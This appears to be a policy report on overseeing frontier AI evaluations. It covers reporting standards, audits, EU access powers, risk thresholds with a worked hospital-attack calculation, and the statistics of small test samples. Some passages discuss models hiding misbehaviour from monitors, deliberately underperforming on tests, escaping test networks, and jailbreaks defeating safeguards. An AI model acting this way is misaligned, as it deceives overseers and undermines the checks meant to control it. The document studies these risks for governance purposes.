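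The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when they go wrong. According to the French presidency's account in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory. The presidency's statement includes no timetable or penalties.

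The directory may be the most useful part, because if it listed every test a company allowed, outsiders could notice when a major model was missing. But the promise to permit "some" testing leaves the company free to choose the tester, the model version and the date, so a developer could keep the promise by letting a friendly university test an old model.

In September, politicians had asked more of developers than the Paris call does, though some developers have signed the Paris call. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a statement, eventually endorsed by 22 leaders, that called for mandatory testing before deployment. It also called for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

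### Reporting standards

A reporting standard gets information from developers by specifying what a decent report contains, so that readers notice what is missing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote such a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The standard's checklist has 28 questions in six groups, 22 or 23 of which would apply to a typical test.

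| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, which results would establish or rule out the ability, and a sample question with the model's answer |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, how the authors wrote and checked the grading rules, and who or what did the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
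| Model performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people performed and how the developer recruited them, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have disproved it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

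These details matter because a developer can change a benchmark and still report results under its original name. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI replaced the original multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. It had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but the score is not directly comparable with published results for the original.

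The questions about time and disagreement are especially useful to a review body. Reviewers can start with results that the developer's own specialists had only two days to interpret, or with conclusions that half of those specialists disputed.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could answer every question perfectly about a benchmark that was far too easy. The checklist also requires only one sample answer, while a reviewer would want all the transcripts, and it has no question about discarded runs. A body could adopt the checklist as the summary at the front of an evaluation record. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward.

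AEF-1 is a minimum standard for the independence, access and openness of third-party evaluations, published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. A review body could ask all outside testers whose results it uses to state which of the AEF-1 conditions they met. This would give a definite meaning to a developer's claim that "independent experts tested the model".

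Neither standard obliges a developer to hand over anything. Customers, investors or a law would have to insist on it.

### Audit contracts and embedded evaluators

Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contract and publish an opinion on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In an audit as they define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

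The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence each one deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. The paper recommends it as the starting point for advanced AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risk across the whole company. The leading developers should reach it soon.
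- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally possible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't possible yet either.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol probably belongs near AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied on OpenAI for part of the evidence. A review body could publish the assurance level beside its advice so that readers don't mistake a modest check for a thorough one.

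Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, for instance after a developer changes the model. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The developer's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version. They also propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence.

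Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and might be hired for such audits, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge its main weakness, that the company under audit would usually pay the auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying. A review body could choose the auditor itself and collect the fee from the developer.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company continuously, whereas an audit contract usually sends people in for a limited period. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

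METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol provides a good argument for embedded evaluators. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring noticed. If a later model behaved better, it might have improved, or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR says that nobody can determine which with a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An embedded evaluator could read the monitoring logs, watch a model during training and see unreported runs. It might also have seen the Hugging Face attack in progress.

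People who share an office with a company's staff also tend to adopt their point of view. American bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners for this reason. A review body should pay the embedded evaluators itself, move them to another developer every year or two, and let them report concerns without the company's permission. If a company hired and paid the evaluators itself, they would be useful to the company, but outsiders would learn little more than before.

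### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has the clearest legal right to developers' test data. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. It can also request information for the Scientific Panel when this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The Commission must state in each request its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

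Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the board of member states. It can do so if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

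The Act left the practical details to later rules. The European Commission set these out in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. The Commission may now ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a developer can't provide a connection too slow for testing.

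The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, though only as far as the evaluation requires. This helps keep the test questions out of the model's training, but it also makes intruders harder to notice. The Commission might let a security team with no role in training keep an encrypted log and open it only after a suspected break-in.

Uuk asked for several improvements to the draft rules. The final rules adopt one, requiring the experts to declare their interests. Uuk also wanted explicit access to model versions with and without safeguards, because testing only the version with safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. The final rules don't mention a version without safeguards, but they forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission could reasonably argue that this prohibition covers safeguards.

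Uuk was less successful on the length of evaluations and the publication of results. The article on access sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although testers broadly agree that longer access allows more thorough work. Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an overview of the final regulation, mentions protection for confidential information but no duty to publish summaries. The EU could therefore obtain better evidence than anyone else and tell the public very little about it.

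The Commission is not required to use these powers, and its staff is small. The powers may mainly affect voluntary negotiations, because a developer that knows the Commission can demand reasoning traces has less reason to refuse them to a reviewer that can only ask.

### Why developers refuse, and what would help

Developers have respectable reasons to withhold some of this material. A body that dismissed them would get less cooperation and might cause real harm.

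An evaluation record can contain trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or writes its prompts, and reviewers may later work for a rival. To reduce this risk, a developer can let a few named reviewers read the most sensitive parts in a secure room at its office, without taking copies. The EU's implementing rules allow a similar restriction when a developer facing a fine asks to see the full evidence against it. The Commission can limit access to the unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and experts, who must tell the Commission if they take certain jobs in the following three years. Reading on site is slower and makes independent analysis harder, so it should be required only for particular documents.

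Weights need stricter protection because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards and copy it indefinitely. Evaluators can usually leave the weights on the developer's computers and send their tests there. A Google-supported report from the British defence institute RUSI sets out the security risks of each level of outside access and proposes controls (RUSI (2026)). Requests for deeper access could be weighed against those risks. A reviewer who wants the weights should explain what they can't learn from an API with reasoning traces.

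Transcripts of biology and cyber tests can be dangerous in themselves. If an unprotected model gives good advice on making a virus more infectious, the transcript contains instructions for doing so. Cleared reviewers with specialist training can read such material while the public gets a redacted version. STREAM suggests that the developer give the hazardous details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI institute favours maximum openness combined with "selective disclosure". It would withhold hazardous data and insights into jailbreaks, partly because published test questions can end up in the next model's training data.

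Developers can easily abuse redaction by labeling embarrassing information as hazardous. Someone outside the company should compare the redacted and unredacted versions and state whether the omissions change the conclusion.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. If an employee writes in a draft that the biology results look worrying, that draft would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued the company. Lawyers who expect every draft to reach a regulator may tell staff to write less down, and the reviewers would then lose the frankest part of the record.

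Aviation has a partial remedy. American pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty for them. An AI law could similarly provide that information a developer volunteers to the review body cannot be the sole basis for a fine. This protection should not cover documents that already existed or deliberate concealment, and it should not block claims by injured people. The AI Security and Innovation Act goes much further. It bans regulatory use of developers' disclosures, so a regulator could learn of a danger and be unable to act on it.

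### Terms for an access agreement

A review body without legal powers will have to rely on a contract with each developer. The contract needs terms on notice, publication, comment and refusal, and their wording matters most when the two sides are in dispute.

The developer should tell the body when it starts training a major new model, so that the body can find suitable reviewers. The developer should deliver the complete record at least 30 days before it first releases the model, even if that release is only to its own staff. If it changes the model after the tests, it should describe the changes and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version. Otherwise the reviewers could spend a month assessing a version that is never released.

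The body should decide what to publish. The contract can list the kinds of detail that the developer may ask it to remove, such as unpublished training methods or working attack code, and give the developer ten days to identify them. If they disagree, a neutral person both accepted in advance should rule within a few days. The body must always be free to publish its overall conclusion and to say that missing information limited it. OpenAI had the legal right to block that kind of statement in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

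Reviewers will misread some of the data, so the developer should be able to correct mistakes by commenting on a draft. The body should print the developer's reply beside the advice but not give it a veto. It should also keep the drafts from before and after the comments and publish a list of the changes, so that readers can check whether the comments affected its conclusions. Without such a list, METR could only assure readers that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

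The body should keep a public record of what it asked for and did not get. Each entry should include the date, the item, the developer's reason, any substitute that either side offered and the effect on the advice. For example, an entry might record that the developer refused to share reasoning traces from 200 biology runs because they would reveal its training methods, and that it also turned down an offer to have two reviewers read them on site. The body would then say in its advice that it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed in biology. If a government had told the developer to refuse, the body should name that government in the entry.

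## Setting and revising thresholds

Even complete evaluation results can't settle a release decision unless someone has stated which results would count against release. It is best to do this before the results arrive, because a developer with a finished model and a launch date will usually find a reason why its score is acceptable, and reviewers who have already seen the score may set the threshold to fit it.

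### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold for biological risk. The same kinds work for cyberattacks.

| Kind | Example | What it can reasonably trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notice to a regulator; a full set of evaluations | Only loosely related to danger |
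| Capability | The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Stronger safeguards; limited access | Doesn't show how likely anyone is to cause harm |
| Outcome | A novice makes a known biological weapon with the model's help | Stronger safeguards; delay while testers check the scenario | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Residual risk | A maximum yearly chance of a stated harm, with safeguards in place | Release, conditions or refusal | Rests on estimates that nobody can make precisely |

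Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, so a computation threshold gives a review body time to find reviewers. But exceeding the threshold can't justify blocking a release. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models while still catching large harmless ones.

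Developers' biology policies use capability thresholds more than any other kind. The Forum thinks that crossing one should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, because good advice doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. A capability result is therefore weak grounds for refusing release, unless no available safeguard would work.

A release decision depends on how much danger remains after safeguards are applied, and only a residual-risk threshold addresses this directly. The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is a residual-risk threshold, but it does not specify a number.

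### From a harm to a test score

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by splitting it into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. An event tree starts with one event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

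The same method can connect a harm to a test score. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Scenario. Criminals break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records. Each year 200 groups try this, and half of them get onto one machine. Of those, 5% go on to reach the main servers, and in a fifth of those cases the hospital can't restore its systems in time. That makes 200 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 disaster a year, costing $50 million.
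2. The step the model would ease. Getting from the first machine to the main servers takes skill that most of the groups lack.
3. A measurable stand-in. Testers put the model on one machine in a copy of the network and count how often it reaches the servers. Real hospitals have staff who might notice, so attackers using the model would succeed half as often as it does in the test.
4. A cut-off. Legislators will tolerate $100 million of extra damage a year, or two more disasters. Attackers' success rate on the eased step can then rise from 5% to 15%, because 200 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 3. The matching test score is 30%.
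5. A safety margin. Better tools might raise the model's score by half after release, so the cut-off at the time of testing is 20%.

Testers need a further margin to allow for chance. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a slightly under 5% chance of succeeding five times or fewer in 50 attempts. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 20% can therefore pass a model only if it succeeds at most five times, a score of 10%. With 500 attempts, they could pass a score of about 17%, which gives developers a good reason to run more tests.

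The next table changes the assumptions about attackers and damage and keeps everything else the same.

| Groups trying each year | Damage per disaster | Highest tolerable success rate on the eased step | Cut-off with margin for better tools | Most successes allowed in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 million | 25% | 33% | 10 |
| 200 | $50 million | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| 400 | $50 million | 10% | 13% | 2 |
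| 200 | $100 million | 10% | 13% | 2 |
| 400 | $100 million | 7.5% | 10% | 1 |

Doubling the number of attackers has the same effect as doubling the damage. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of two about either, so a model with four successes might pass or fail depending on which experts the body asked. They can use the calculation to identify which assumption they disagree about, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

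It can also go wrong if the model makes more than one step easier. A model that moves skilfully through a network probably also helps attackers get in and stay hidden. If it raised the chance of getting in from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the hospital's recovery fails from 20% to 30%, a success rate of 15% on the middle step would lead to nearly seven disasters a year instead of three. Bayesian networks can represent how the probability of one step depends on the others, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates for them.

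Safeguards reduce the number of attackers in the calculation. If only 50 of the 200 groups could get past the model's refusals and monitoring, the cut-off would rise from 20% to 60%. A model that scored 40% could go on sale only with those safeguards.

### Comparing the developers' wordings

Developers' published thresholds rarely contain numbers like these. The Forum collected its members' biology thresholds in May 2025, and the table compares how three members defined dangerous help for non-experts.

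| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | An actor with few resources |
| How much help | "Significantly assist" in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | "Meaningful" assistance in creating a known threat | "Significantly assist" with scientific protocols that have harmful uses, so that the ability to cause mass casualties rises substantially |
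| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |

The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave the decision to each developer's judgement. The basis of comparison can matter just as much. For example, novices might complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with the online resources of 2023, 25% with the models already on sale and 30% with a new model. The new model would triple their success by OpenAI's standard, which uses the 2021 baseline, and double it by Anthropic's, which uses the 2023 one. An expert who compared it with the models already on sale would see an improvement of a fifth and might reasonably call that insignificant.

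Anthropic has since adopted two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping more capable groups make novel ones. Two experts could disagree about a model that helped trained virologists plan changes to a known virus in a third of the usual time. One might call the result a known weapon made faster, and the other might call it novel because existing vaccines might not work against it.

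OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers novel threats, but a model can instead reach it by producing a regulated agent from start to finish through connected equipment, without human help. A model that could do this only for known agents would be at OpenAI's upper level but Anthropic's lower one.

The cyber thresholds differed even more. In May 2025 Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. Google DeepMind's framework at the time included a threshold for cutting the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. That September, the company replaced it with a threshold based on additional expected harm. OpenAI's levels depend mostly on automation. A model that cut the cost of a high-impact attack from $100,000 to $8,000, but still needed a skilled person to direct it, would have crossed Google DeepMind's older threshold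 and might well have fallen short of OpenAI's High level.

OpenAI has now applied both of its cyber levels to real models. It first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, because it judged that Astra could attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted security researchers, and rated it Critical too.

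The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives scores for three OpenAI models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, scored 32.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, both rated Critical. If the boundary between High and Critical corresponds to a score on this test, it lies between 32.1% and 42.4%. OpenAI relies on an overall judgement, so an outsider could not predict its rating for a model that scored 37%.

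Experts could also disagree about the evidence from real software. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity in its Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. One expert could say that few programs have been examined as closely as these two, so the model is clearly Critical. Another could reply that two programs aren't "many" systems, and that helping researchers doesn't show what the model can do alone.

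OpenAI's cautious rating seems right, and the company had other evidence. But a threshold could prevent this argument by requiring, for example, successful attacks on at least five of ten named systems with no human input after the first instruction.

### Who should set them

Developers set most of these thresholds themselves. They know their models best and can correct a bad threshold within weeks, but they lose money when a threshold stops a release. Legislators have the authority to decide for the public, but an exact score written into law may be out of date before they can amend it.

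The hospital example suggests a way to divide the work. Legislators, or officials who answer to them, should decide whether to tolerate two extra disasters a year, because the decision is made on behalf of patients who never agreed to the risk. Independent experts should estimate the number of attackers and how closely a test resembles a real hospital. Developers and testers are best placed to suggest the tests.

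There is good reason to have a separate standards committee set the cut-off, even though a review body has enough expertise to do so and would see results from every company. A body that both set the cut-off and judged models against it could avoid an awkward verdict on an important model by moving the cut-off, and it might be slow to admit that its own test was bad. The Federation of American Scientists has argued for separating the organisation that sets a standard from the one that verifies compliance. The committee would learn slowly if it never saw any results, so the review body should report to it regularly on where the thresholds were unclear or the tests misleading.

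A government can also use a classified benchmark, as the June executive order does. Officials run the model on secret tasks and apply a cut-off that they need not publish. Secret tasks are unlikely to leak into a model's training data, and they can draw on material that no developer has, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "asset gain" for the ability a model gains from such restricted material.

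A classified benchmark is a good way to find out what a hostile state might do with a model. It may be a poor guide to what a criminal gang could do without secret flaws to exploit, and Goemans and colleagues warn that results obtained with restricted assets are hard to generalise. Outsiders also can't tell whether the cut-off changed when a favoured company's model came up for review. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the scenario, the number of tasks and the date of every change to the cut-off, and by letting a few security-cleared members of the review body check the scores.

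### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested thresholds for all the leading developers. He wants developers to compare models by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

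On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

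OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to go beyond a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Rosario (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal.

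Perplexity has an advantage over training computation because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, but companies can't yet compare their figures easily. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total −ln p of 100 for a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. The second would seem much closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better.

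Microsoft, which uses the same token system as OpenAI, has already reported 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test set. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might measure prediction per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need a shared test set.

The harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved greatly in that time, mostly through longer reasoning and training done after pretraining. A developer close to a perplexity limit could stop pretraining and work on those instead. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's own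 post lists reasoning among the gains that perplexity misses.

Perplexity would work well as a trigger for notifying a review body and starting tests, possibly months before release. It is too indirect to justify stopping development by itself, and Pachocki proposes combining it with other measurements. The condition for going beyond the limit needs equal care. Unless developers agree in advance on what a better monitor must be able to catch, any developer that reaches the limit will be tempted to announce one immediately.

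### Why thresholds go out of date

A sensible threshold may become useless within months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured log-perplexity, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Still, a body that revised its thresholds once a year would be taking a considerable risk.

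A test also becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum, because a much better model can then score only slightly higher, and faulty questions may account for most of the remaining errors. GPT-6 Cyber scored 16 points more on ExploitGym than its predecessor, and three more gains of that size would take the score to about 98%. The body should have a harder test ready well before then and run both tests for a while, so that it can work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old cut-off.

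A model can also become more capable after release without being changed. More computation lets it reason for longer or make several attempts and combine them. OpenAI reported strong improvements on ExploitGym when it let its GPT-5.6 models reason more. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as the larger o3-mini after researchers found a better way to combine its attempts.

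Tools and surrounding software have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found an unknown flaw in real software in 2024. Once someone has designed such a system, others can easily copy it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. A model's developer can't test every combination of model and software before release.

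Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers estimate what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. In the hospital example, testers would give the model the computation and tools that a criminal group could afford over several months. If the model then scored double its ordinary test result, instead of 1.5 times, the cut-off would have to fall from 20% to 15%.

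Safeguards can change even faster. The model that scored 40% was acceptable because three-quarters of the groups couldn't get past its safeguards. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, the cut-off immediately drops back to 20%, and the model is far above it. A developer may also weaken a safeguard to save money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so the company has a continuing reason to reduce it.

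### Rules for revision

Different parts of a threshold need different timetables. A standards committee could replace worn-out tests every three months, as Hassabis suggested for his body, and reconsider the cut-offs and safety margins every six. Legislators could revisit the amount of harm they are willing to tolerate every two years or so. Some events should start an early revision of the threshold concerned:

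- A model scores above 80% on the test.
- Outsiders get a better result from a released model than the safety margin allowed for.
- Someone defeats a safeguard that the release depended on, or the developer removes it.
- An accident or near miss follows a route that the scenario left out.
- Perplexity or another early indicator changes much faster than the committee expected at the last revision.

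The attack on Hugging Face would have met the fourth condition. OpenAI concluded from the attack that sealed test environments alone can't contain its most capable models, and now trains them without live internet access.

Raising a threshold early is dangerous when a model has just crossed it. If the committee does this once, developers will expect the same treatment and lobby for higher thresholds when they should be adding safeguards. The new threshold might be correct, but nobody outside the committee could tell whether it was raised because of the evidence or the launch date.

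In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. On the same day, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defines the term. To its credit, OpenAI still used the existing definition and declared Astra Critical. Had it first published a narrower definition and then rated Astra High, few people would have believed the rating. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes, made since the previous report, to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

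The body could prevent most of the damage by judging each model against the thresholds in force when the developer gave notice of its training. The committee could lower a threshold at once, but a raised threshold would apply only to models whose training starts after the change. For a year after any change, the body would report results under both the old and new thresholds. If the old threshold would hold back a plainly harmless model, the official who decides on releases could grant it a public exception, with reasons, which would be easier to challenge than a new rule.

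The committee should also keep the old wording where people can find it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does something similar for the company's safety goals. One entry preserves the text of a goal from 19 February, its target date, and the dates Anthropic met it and removed it from the current list. A log of thresholds would need the same details and the names of any models that were near the threshold when it changed.

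A threshold can rise even if nobody rewrites it. In the hospital example, attackers succeed 5% of the time without the model, and the threshold allows a new model to add ten percentage points. If the committee uses the resulting 15% as the baseline for the next model, that model can raise the success rate to 25%, and the one after that to 35%. Each model adds only the two disasters a year that legislators agreed to tolerate, but after three models there are seven a year instead of one.

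Comparing every model with what was available in a fixed year, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their biology thresholds, avoids this drift. The Forum worries that a fixed year may become too rigid as other technology improves, and a comparison with 2021 will eventually attribute to a new model help that anyone can get elsewhere. The body could report comparisons with both the fixed year and the present, using the first to track the total danger and the second to judge how much a release would add.

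## Reviewing one model and writing the advice

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 July 2027 and sends its evaluation record to a review body on 1 June. Nine members take the case and apply the threshold from the hospital example, which requires that Heron, tested without safeguards, reach the main servers of a copied hospital network in fewer than 20% of attempts. Testers can be confident of that only if they count at most five successes in 50 attempts, and the developer reports exactly five.

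### Thirty days, step by step

| Days | Step | What would stop the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Completeness check | The record lacks something the finding depends on; the 30 days don't start until it arrives |
| 3–5 | Reading, and questions to the developer | The answers, due by day 8, show that the developer tested a different version from the one it will release |
| 6–15 | Repeat tests | The model gets out of the test network, or a result is too alarming to wait; the body tells the responsible official that day |
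| 16–17 | Closed meeting | Conflicts of interest leave fewer than six members able to vote |
| 18–19 | Draft | Members can't trace a conclusion to evidence; they use their one extension to get it |
| 20–29 | Developer's comments | The developer changes the model, or proves an error that could reverse the finding |
| 30 | Advice | The developer withdraws the model; the body publishes that fact |
| 30 | Public version | A dispute over secrets can hold back particular passages, but not the conclusion |

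If a developer refuses to answer questions, the reviewers should record the refusal and continue the review. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping quiet.

In Heron's case, the completeness check shows that only the runs the developer discarded are missing. The developer sends them the same afternoon. All three had crashed early, so the review starts on time.

The reviewers then work out what kind of argument the developer is making. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds. A developer can show that a model is weaker than one already judged safe, that it lacks a skill without which an attack would fail, or that people who use it in a realistic simulation do no better than people without it. Heron's developer makes the second argument, that criminals who get into a hospital network will still get stuck on the way to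 the main servers. The reviewers therefore ask for evidence that Heron doesn't make the other steps easier. They also ask for the reasoning traces and computation limit for each run.

Ten days is enough to repeat one or two important tests, but not the whole record. In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimated one to two weeks for tests with some manual work and several weeks for the deepest tests, which can include trials with human participants. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September 2026. It used five tasks to examine two claims about whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, and did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

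### What ten attempts can show

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test much like Heron's, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version did so in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

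With so few runs, luck matters a great deal. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.30 + 0.19 ± 0.34) ÷ 1.38, or 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is 31% to 83%.

If a body required a success rate below 20% on this network, the first result would not settle whether the model met the requirement, and the second would put the model above the limit. A developer that had to prove its model was below the limit would fail with either result. Running the test 100 times would help, since 30 successes would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%.

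The two results are weak evidence that the later version was better. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap this large would appear about 37% of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had failed to complete, so luck is less likely to explain all the results together.

Even an 11% success rate, the bottom of the first interval, could matter to a hospital. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders might notice the first few attempts and shut the attacker out. AISI's network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute draws no conclusion about well-defended systems. Neither result could therefore settle whether the model reached OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns reasonably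 well-defended targets.

Reviewers should also look at where the failed runs ended. The early version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, so many of its failed runs were partly successful. On the second network, which imitates industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. Reviewers can learn little from that failure about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

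### What no successes can rule out

A record with no successes is more reassuring when it covers more attempts. If a model's true success rate is p, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably possible. For more than about 20 attempts, this rate is close to 3 ÷ n.

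| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still reasonably possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
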